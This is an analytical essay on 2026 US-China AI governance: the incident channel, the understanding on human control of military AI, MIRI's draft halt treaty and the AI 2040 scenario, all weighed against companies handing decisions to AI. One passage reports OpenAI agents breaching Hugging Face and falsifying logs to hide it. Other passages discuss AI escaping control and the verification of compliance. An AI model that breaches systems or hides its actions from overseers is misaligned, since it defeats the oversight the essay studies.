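The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believed the United States was negotiating from strength. He doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading, and said he wanted to roll out American practices and values to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

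Bessent met Chinese officials again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents. But on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). Late the next day, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

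On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected each side to use the dialogue to share how it checks powerful models before launch and how it keeps "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent revealed the understanding on military decisions in a television interview, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in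 Miami.

### How each government describes the deal

Both sides put the September commitments in writing, and the two versions are very similar. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Xinhua uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both countries had agreed on the new term. The difference probably doesn't affect what the channel covers, because the Trump administration uses the two terms for the same technology.

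Both texts promise a channel for incidents without defining what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

The two governments differ more in their other statements than in these texts. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Guangming Online reported in *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That commitment is not among Xinhua's eight points. Xi wanted the countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

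In November, Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This brought the two sides' language closer together, as Bessent had already spoken of human judgment in command. Taken literally, Xi's goal would rule out an economy that people could no longer steer. But he stated it as a shared aim and placed no duty on any company, and Bessent offered only to compare practices.

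### People in military decisions

The understanding on military decisions is the least documented. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included it. The public account comes from Bessent's description on CNBC.

He also described the arrangement's scope in two different ways. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

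*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approves an operation only once, at the start, delegates nearly every later decision. Companies face the same question when they decide what counts as human approval.

China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Still, Bessent's version fits what China had already said. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that a spokesperson for China's defence ministry called in March for human control of all relevant weapon systems. Xi and Joe Biden also set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's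 version extends that principle to other military operations.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make. In one variant of Critch's flash war, the war happens even though people are watching the screens.

### What the commitments touch

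| Subject | What the two sides have said | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | They will set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments put it in writing but did not define an incident |
| War | People must take part in major military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |
| War | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication | China's written list of September |
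| Testing | They will exchange practices for testing models before release | An American expectation, from Bessent's speech |
| Pace of development | No limit | Trump opposed one in September |
| AI in companies | No rule on delegation | |

Trump's joint guardrails could belong in any row, since nobody has said what they are.

The two governments can carry out the military understanding by giving orders to their own forces. Neither has agreed to order a bank or a retailer to do anything, so the two wholesalers in the invented example would still delegate.

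Bessent's plan to compare testing practices comes closest to affecting companies, because it concerns the models they buy. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices rose when two models set them in the same market, and testing either model alone could have missed this. If the United States and China exchanged ways of testing many models together, developers might find such behaviour before their customers did. But governments can exchange good practices without requiring anyone to follow them, and companies can still replace managers with models that pass every test.

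### Neither government accepted a slowdown

When Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", he meant that the rules should stay as they were. The Los Angeles Times took the post to mean that he would not negotiate limits on development. His tone changed two months later, when he announced joint guardrails. Even so, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer he wanted only moderate regulation, and none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A strict cap on capability would be hard to reconcile with that condition. A tax on automation or a rule requiring human approval might be too, because both would reduce the profits that investors expect from AI.

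Bessent treated the race as separate from the military understanding. He said the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

China's position is harder to establish. Trump said that Xi also wanted to leave the technology alone, but Xi's public remarks emphasised control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that those remarks reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain AI. A leader who insisted on human control might have to accept a slowdown if developers could not keep AI under human control. Xi has not said this in the statements the two governments released. He asked for more communication and coordination, which developers could accommodate without slowing down.

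The United States is trying to slow China by other means. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. These competitive measures may delay Chinese developers, but they don't limit how fast American developers can go. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage.

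The United States and China have not made a racing agreement, so their 2026 arrangements are a poor test of the claim that economic loss of control could happen despite one. They are even further from agreeing to a limit strict enough to keep AI too unreliable to replace managers.

### What the incident channel could catch

The channel could still be useful if AI failures in business began to cross borders. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting disagreed about what the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

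Suppose an American retailer's purchasing agents and a Chinese supplier's sales agents react to each other, as the Amazon booksellers' programs did, and cancel so many orders that a port comes to a standstill. Every agent had permission to do what it did, so Triolo's trigger would not apply, though Chan's could. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. Under that standard, most commercial failures would go unreported unless they grew very large.

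Someone also has to tell each government what has happened. Triolo said both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In the port example, the company that built the model might not know about the failure, because its customers run the agents. The reporting requirement would therefore have to cover the retailer and the supplier too.

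A law like that would be a mild deployment rule. Companies could keep delegating, and the cost of filing reports would drive little business abroad. Regulators would learn which firms' systems depend on each other, information they would need before they could safely switch any of them off. The incident channel could give both governments a reason to pass such laws, because neither can warn the other about failures it doesn't know about.

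A channel between Washington and Beijing would still miss some failures. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face, nearly 700 of them according to VOA, tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, which could keep any government from learning of an incident. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and the channel would not by itself have alerted Australia.

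Gradual disempowerment might produce no incident to report. If companies replace their managers one at a time while goods get cheaper, Washington would have no reason on any given day to send Beijing an urgent message. The channel would help governments notice sudden failures, but a warning would not give them the ability to intervene, which Chin and colleagues' account of control also requires.

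The dialogue could help indirectly if regular talks eased the mutual fear that drives the rival cultures in Critch's story. Governments might then feel less pressure to let companies delegate to AI.

### Near the limit or a first step

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which McGuire thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. He still saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

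Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system.

These views are compatible, because a small agreement can be all that is possible now and still make a larger one easier. But they lead to different expectations about what comes next, and the Shenzhen meeting partly supports both. The leaders moved on to military decisions and promised guardrails that Trump had ruled out in September, so the limit on what they can agree may not be fixed. But they published no terms, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China was threatening countermeasures over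 the new chip rules that same week.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it. Summits rarely settle such details. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, provided both sides protect sensitive information. That would be especially hard with commercial failures, because a company that reports one may reveal to a rival country how its business works.

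## Draft treaties that would halt the most capable AI

The deals of 2026 put no limit on how fast AI may improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement that would stop that progress almost completely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that no one be allowed to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They fear that such an AI would escape human control and might kill everyone. Few agreements to limit the AI race could be stricter, so if companies could still hand the economy over to AI under this one, they could do so under weaker ones too.

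### Limits on training and research

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only when its members agree. Each of the two countries could also veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

The draft treaties limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

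| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

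A cap on computing power would limit AI's abilities only for a while, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted training run could match a model that once needed 27 times as many operations. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

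### Chips, inspections and enforcement

Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach the upper threshold in under three hours.

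Inspectors would watch the chips in person and with cameras, and measure how much power the chips draw. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections would hinder training but still let companies serve customers.

If one government suspected a secret site, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so a suspected government that sat on the Council could block it. The two powers would then depend on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers. Penalties would start with sanctions and extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

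Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign their draft treaty in 2025. In September 2026, US Senator Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Days later, the two leaders announced a dialogue and an incident channel. These resemble early steps in the draft's timetable, which puts communication channels well before any limits.

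### What companies could still do

Companies could keep using the AI they already have. The draft mentions existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips, and it does not restrict research on industrial automation or on robots for specific tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes the draft as its model, also assumes that AI companies would stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models.

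This permission preserves valuable services, which makes the agreement easier to accept, and it gives countries a reason to join, since outsiders could not buy AI chips. It is also realistic, because developers have already published many large models that nobody can recall. It also simplifies inspection, because it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what people are doing with an old one.

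None of these reasons implies that delegation is harmless. Scher and colleagues list rapid automation among the dangers of AI and say it could destabilise economies. They think humanity would probably survive that but might not survive AI that stops being a passive tool. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute this ranking, because they think people could lose control permanently through automation alone.

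### How far existing models could go

There seems to be no good estimate of how much work companies could delegate to AI if it stopped improving today, but they have clearly not reached the limit. Few of the organisations in Anthropic's survey used agents for whole processes, and a model from 2023 was good enough for the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues.

Existing models could also become more useful. A bank could train one further on its own loan decisions, and would need no one's permission if the training used fewer than 10²² operations. The draft warns that new ways of prompting an old model might greatly improve its performance.

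Developers could also build specialised systems. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about the race to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) note that several superhuman but narrow systems might together bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. The draft would also let robots take over the supply chain for chips and power, an outcome Mohseni warned about, provided the robots' abilities stayed narrow.

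The main obstacle would be mistakes. OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Small error rates also compound over a series of decisions. An AI system that gets each decision right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Companies would probably delegate decisions where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, such as adjusting a price, but keep people involved in longer processes. On this evidence, a halt today would still allow much more delegation, but probably not a Production Web that can run without people.

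One clause would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, to stop any country from building up the capacity for a sudden breakout. This could matter more to workers than the limits on training, because a cap would restrict the total work AI could do. Companies would use the scarce computing power where it was most profitable, and people would still have to do the rest.

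### Why governments might keep a halt

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

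The paper therefore models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In its illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's payoff table swaps these last two figures, but its text makes the intended order clear.)

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. Verification can therefore be imperfect, as long as it makes each state confident enough that the other is complying. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work between countries that distrust each other if each has enough confidence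 that the other is constrained.

The result depends on how much each state values racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than one-third confident that the other would comply. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, just as delegating was for the two wholesalers. A government that felt sure it could control superintelligence might value racing alone that highly.

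Mutual restraint may also be worth less to the country that is behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. MIRI's draft has this problem because each country would keep the models it had when the halt began.

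Ordinary companies have much less reason than governments to hold back. A government may decide not to build superintelligence because its own project could destroy the government itself. But if Arden lets AI set its prices, it gains customers and adds almost nothing to the risk that people lose control of the economy. Even if its managers were certain that every rival would keep requiring human approval for prices, they could still prefer to let AI decide.

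### The link between checking and separation

Even states that want an arms treaty may fail to agree on one, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that this problem eases when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It also eases when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the country's economy and armed forces, because inspecting it then exposes little else.

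Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because an army and a retailer can use the same model, and both may use it throughout their operations. They recommend a treaty on superintelligence alone, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no business could depend on a system that did not exist yet.

A treaty on superintelligence is easy to check because it leaves out the AI that companies use every day, which is the AI they delegate to. Extending the treaty to cover delegation would remove the exclusion that makes it easy to check.

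The difficulty may be smaller for some deployment rules. A national regulator could check whether a person approves each loan without showing foreign inspectors anything of military value. Other governments would still have to trust the regulator to do its job, but if that trust were misplaced, they would lose some business and their survival would not be at risk.

A halt could even encourage delegation to AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might benefit from general AI by spreading it through its economy rather than by developing it first. If a treaty stopped countries from racing to develop better models, governments that still wanted an advantage would have more reason to push their companies to adopt existing models quickly.

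### When the most capable models are products

Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 about a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. But in 2026, the most capable models are commercial products or closely related to them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency said Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the government barred foreigners from using either model, which led to the June suspension.

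The separation has largely failed for finished models, since Fable 5 was both a product and a security concern, and ordinary customers lost it when the government acted. It holds up better for training, because a very large training run still differs from serving customers, and no business depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's draft treaty distinguishes between making new models and using old ones in the same way.

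That line may not last. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed much less computing power. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to verify whether an AI is benign or dangerous.

A more serious problem is that, by the draft's own reasoning, limits on training may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues say such limits are enough only if governments halt training before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model could cause a catastrophe in use, or do a substantial part of AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people use it, through more invasive checks. In August 2025, they did not think existing models had clearly reached the point of advancing AI research that much. That is harder to argue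 after Mythos and after OpenAI's agents began finishing nearly half of the shorter research tasks, although people at OpenAI still set the priorities.

If models have passed that point, inspectors enforcing a halt today would have to check how customers use AI. That would mean working inside the economy, where Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be hardest. Even then, inspectors might do little to slow delegation, because someone looking for cyberattacks or forbidden research would have no reason to stop a system that chooses suppliers.

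### The case that a strict halt is enough

A strict and early halt might prevent economic loss of control without any rule about companies. If AI stays too unreliable to replace managers, companies will keep their managers because doing so is more profitable. This is the exception in the two-company example. The date of the halt matters a great deal, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October 2026. The version of the draft that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. AI that can't do that would probably also be unable to run most companies without help.

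The draft would also help people intervene. In Critch's stories, officials who want to shut down the Production Web find no way to do it without civil war. Under the draft, governments would know where every large cluster was, and inspectors could have chips switched off if they could not verify how the chips were being used. Governments could use the same records and powers to enforce later rules on companies, as long as the economy could still function without the chips.

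Countries outside the agreement could not easily become havens for automated companies, because they could not buy the chips. This is close to what Shulman had in mind when he argued that great powers could deal with such havens. But a country inside the agreement could still loosen its business rules, which the draft does not cover.

A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power, which Scher and colleagues argue they would need to do even if researchers solved alignment quickly. Citizens would be in a good position to demand lasting protections during the halt because their work would still be needed.

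Kulveit and colleagues' full argument requires AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. A halt that came early enough and lasted would prevent developers from building such AI. A strict enough agreement on AI racing could therefore stop companies from automating away human control.

### Late halts and halts that end

However, governments may act too late. Scher and colleagues expect the political will for a halt to appear once leaders understand the danger, and it may take very capable AI to convince them. By then, companies could already own systems good enough to replace their managers. The ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations would not take those systems away, even if their training had exceeded that limit.

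A halt also has to last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold for 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also do matching safety research that each can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring also costs half as much. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. MIRI's draft would slow the growth in computing power by limiting chip production, but MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and Scher and colleagues say that even five years might not be enough.

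Governments might prefer an agreement with an end date, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expected it to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand. Companies could also prepare by reorganising their work around the systems they expected to buy. Delegation to AI might then rise suddenly when the agreement ended, giving governments less time to react than if AI had improved gradually. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new international organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. The organisation would have little precedent to follow, because none of the arms and environmental treaties the paper surveys states the conditions under which it would end.

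MIRI's draft has no end date, but it suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and governments can prevent misuse. It leaves leaders to decide whether unemployment and concentrated power must be solved first. If leaders decided these problems could wait, the halt would end with highly capable, obedient AI going on sale to competing companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence under those conditions. Governments might face the same decision sooner under a managed slowdown than under a halt.

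## AI 2040: a scenario in which a US–China deal holds

MIRI's draft would hold AI roughly where it is. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) also imagines a deal between the US and China, but one that lets AI keep improving under supervision until it can do almost any job as well as the best human experts. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *Plan A* presents the group's recommendations as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. In the scenario, the deal holds and the race stops, but only 8% of Americans have a job by 2036–37.

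The six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, think superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its American leaders make only good decisions while everyone else behaves naturally. The story is not evidence of what would happen, but it is telling that people who badly want a deal expect so much automation under one that works.

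### How the deal works

The two governments start by finding the AI chips. Few companies can design or make advanced ones, so governments can post inspectors in their factories and order them to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. AI 2040 estimates that a search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country's chips then go to licensed sites that the other country may audit.

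The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. It might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Other countries join later, and the members form a Consortium. Each government regulates its own companies, while the others can check what those companies are doing.

Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling AI, but only below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. The companies must also publish almost everything about how they train their AI. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency and says it would largely end the race among developers, because a company gains little from discovering an algorithm that its rivals can read about.

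Each country also puts its new chips in data centres that the other can destroy if it detects cheating, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The United States keeps nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China keeps its own in Canada. The chips run only while they receive encrypted messages from the rival government.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
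|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States adopts the plan after an election dominated by AI |
| 2032 | The American cap on robots stands at 80 million |
| 2033 | American output is growing by more than 80% a year |
| About 2035 | AI matches top human experts at almost every task, and the countries pause there |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have a job |
| 2037 | Lie detectors for AI become reliable |
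| 2040 | Governments hand some of their powers to AI, and work on superintelligence resumes |

The authors doubt that a longer or earlier pause would last, though it might seem safer. Alexander points out that the New START nuclear weapons treaty expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Someone could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to build dangerous AI in secret, though the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade.

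*AI 2040* calls a near-total halt Plan S and considers it the most promising alternative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it objects that people would not tolerate a halt for long, so an agreement has to allow continued progress and give them some benefit. Rapid automation is therefore one of the things that keep the US–China deal in place.

### An economy that needs few workers

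In the scenario, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, according to Peter McCluskey's mostly favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. Seven years of 80% growth would multiply output by about 61. McCluskey expects growth closer to 30–60% a year, which would multiply it by about 6 to 27 over the same period.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts the whole forecast. He thinks it moves much too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that can reliably and legally replace workers. In a discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of its authors replied that fast exponential growth follows once AI can run the entire supply chain for robots and chips. If Krier is right, companies would delegate to AI more slowly than in the scenario, but they could still do so for the same reasons.

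Kokotajlo wants AI to spread through the economy. He told Rodriguez that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. Plan A aims for roughly that order. It slows the automation of AI research, because automated research could lead to runaway progress, and lets the automation of everything else go ahead. In the scenario, companies are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed by 2033, which amounts to the thinking time of 1.2 billion people who never sleep.

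He also thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. If so, people would still delegate a lot more to AI even under MIRI's halt.

No single company or country dominates this economy. Because the research is public and the ceiling applies to everyone, companies in many countries catch up. Davidson reports that the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. China's share rises from 8% to 20%, and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%.

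In the scenario, most Americans live on a citizens' dividend. The government charges companies for permits to run robots and computing power, then shares most of the money among all adults. The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Under either set of figures, nearly every household comes to depend on the state for most of its income within a few years.

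### Why stopping the race was not enough

The deal ends the contest to build superintelligence first, but AI 2040 predicts that rivalry will return through the economy. Suppose the American and Chinese economies started out the same size, and the American economy grew by 150% a year while the Chinese economy grew by 100%. After ten years the American economy would be about nine times as large, and the United States could overpower China without breaking any rule about AI. Rapid growth would also give more people the means to make new weapons, such as engineered diseases.

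The members of the Consortium therefore allow AI-enabled industry to operate only in special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also limit the growth of robot and computing production to fourfold a year. In 2032, this limit allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to that of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

AI 2040 supports part of the economic argument. It proposes the strictest agreement to limit racing that its authors thought would last, and still concludes that the agreement needs a deployment rule beside it. But its main concern is war and new weapons, and its deployment rule is better suited to those dangers than to companies that no longer answer to people.

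### What a permit slows

The cap works like a market for pollution permits. A company needs a permit for each robot, and the government issues only as many as the cap allows. Companies can trade permits, so they tend to go to whoever gains most from a robot. In the scenario, demand pushes the price to about $200,000. McCluskey would expect a higher price.

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot costs $50,000 to buy and run for five years, or $250,000 with the permit. Even with the permit, the warehouse would buy the robot to replace a worker who earns $60,000 a year, since that saves $300,000 in wages over the five years, but it would keep a worker who earns $45,000, since replacing them saves only $225,000. The permit acts like the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, at least for manual work.

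But the cap rises quickly. Eighty million robots is about half the number of Americans employed today. After one more year of fourfold growth, the limit would be 320 million, or nearly one for every American. The cap would give governments some control over the pace of automation, but it would delay the replacement of most manual workers by only a year or two.

It would do even less to slow the delegation of decisions. An AI system that sets prices, chooses suppliers or refuses loans needs no robot. It needs computing power, but the American limit works out at about 15 H100s per person, close to the point where MIRI's draft would require inspection. If computing power became expensive, a company would give up the least valuable uses first, and a management decision that takes a few seconds of computing can be worth a lot. The permits limit how many machines a company runs, but they don't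 require a person to give the orders.

McCluskey thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already had. They would also argue about what counts as a robot. Within the United States, he fears that Democrats would demand a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth.

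He suggests leaving the cap out of the main deal for a year or two, and thinks the authors expect this too. But he expects a large shock to employment in about 2031, so a cap that started in 2032 would come a little late to help workers. One of the authors answered Krier's charge of central planning by calling tradable permits the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. That may be a fair defence of permits, but it leaves open how the two countries would divide them.

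### Which pressures to delegate remain

Plan A greatly weakens the pressure from rivalry between governments. Each can see the other's research, and neither can pull far ahead in AI or robots. Their officials would have less reason to push companies to automate for national security, though each country would still want its companies to make the most of a limited number of robots.

The race among developers weakens too. They can still compete on price, privacy and service, but they no longer gain much by rushing out a more capable model.

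Competition between ordinary companies probably gets stronger. Every company can buy AI about as good as its rivals', so a wholesaler like Arden can get ahead of Brook by letting its model decide more, but not by having a better model. AI 2040's response to Krier seems to accept that markets work this way. It says that, as things stand, companies will choose what the market wants over a safer or more beneficial path. Plan A gives governments more time to respond to those choices, but leaves the companies' incentives much as they are.

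Today, people limit how much they delegate to AI mainly because it makes mistakes. Plan A removes most of that reason, because the countries pause only when AI is as good as the best human experts. Pausing there prevents superintelligence, but that level of AI is far too capable for managers to keep their jobs.

Permits make each extra robot or data centre more expensive, but AI would still be easier to scale up than human expertise.

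The dividend also has the unintended effect of encouraging delegation to AI, because it makes people more expensive to employ. Someone who receives $45,000 a year without working, and soon much more, will want high pay to take a dull job. Robot permits counteract this in warehouses and factories, but little does so in offices, where the pressure to use AI instead of people would probably grow.

Plan A also worsens the loss of skills. If only 8% of people work, few students have a reason to train as loan officers or purchasing managers. After a decade, a company that wanted to put people back in charge might struggle to find anyone who knew how to do the job.

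Regulatory competition gets weaker because a country that loosened its rules to attract automated companies could not bring in more robots and chips than its limit allowed. It could still attract the most profitable companies by letting them operate without human approval, unless the members also agreed on a common approval standard.

### Who directs the companies and the government

Kokotajlo expects competition and openness to restrain AI companies. With many firms selling equivalent products, he thinks none could use large numbers of AIs to manipulate elections. He compares the published research to the ingredient label on food, because it would help buyers choose a system that is not secretly working for someone else. But the research describes how developers train AI, not how their customers use it, so the public still could not tell which decisions a bank or retailer had handed over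 to AI.

Governments could find out much more because officials would have physical access to nearly everything that people and companies do with AI, according to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The plan includes promises to some customers that nobody will keep their data, but even partial promises would cover only about 0.1% of the computing power the plan allows.

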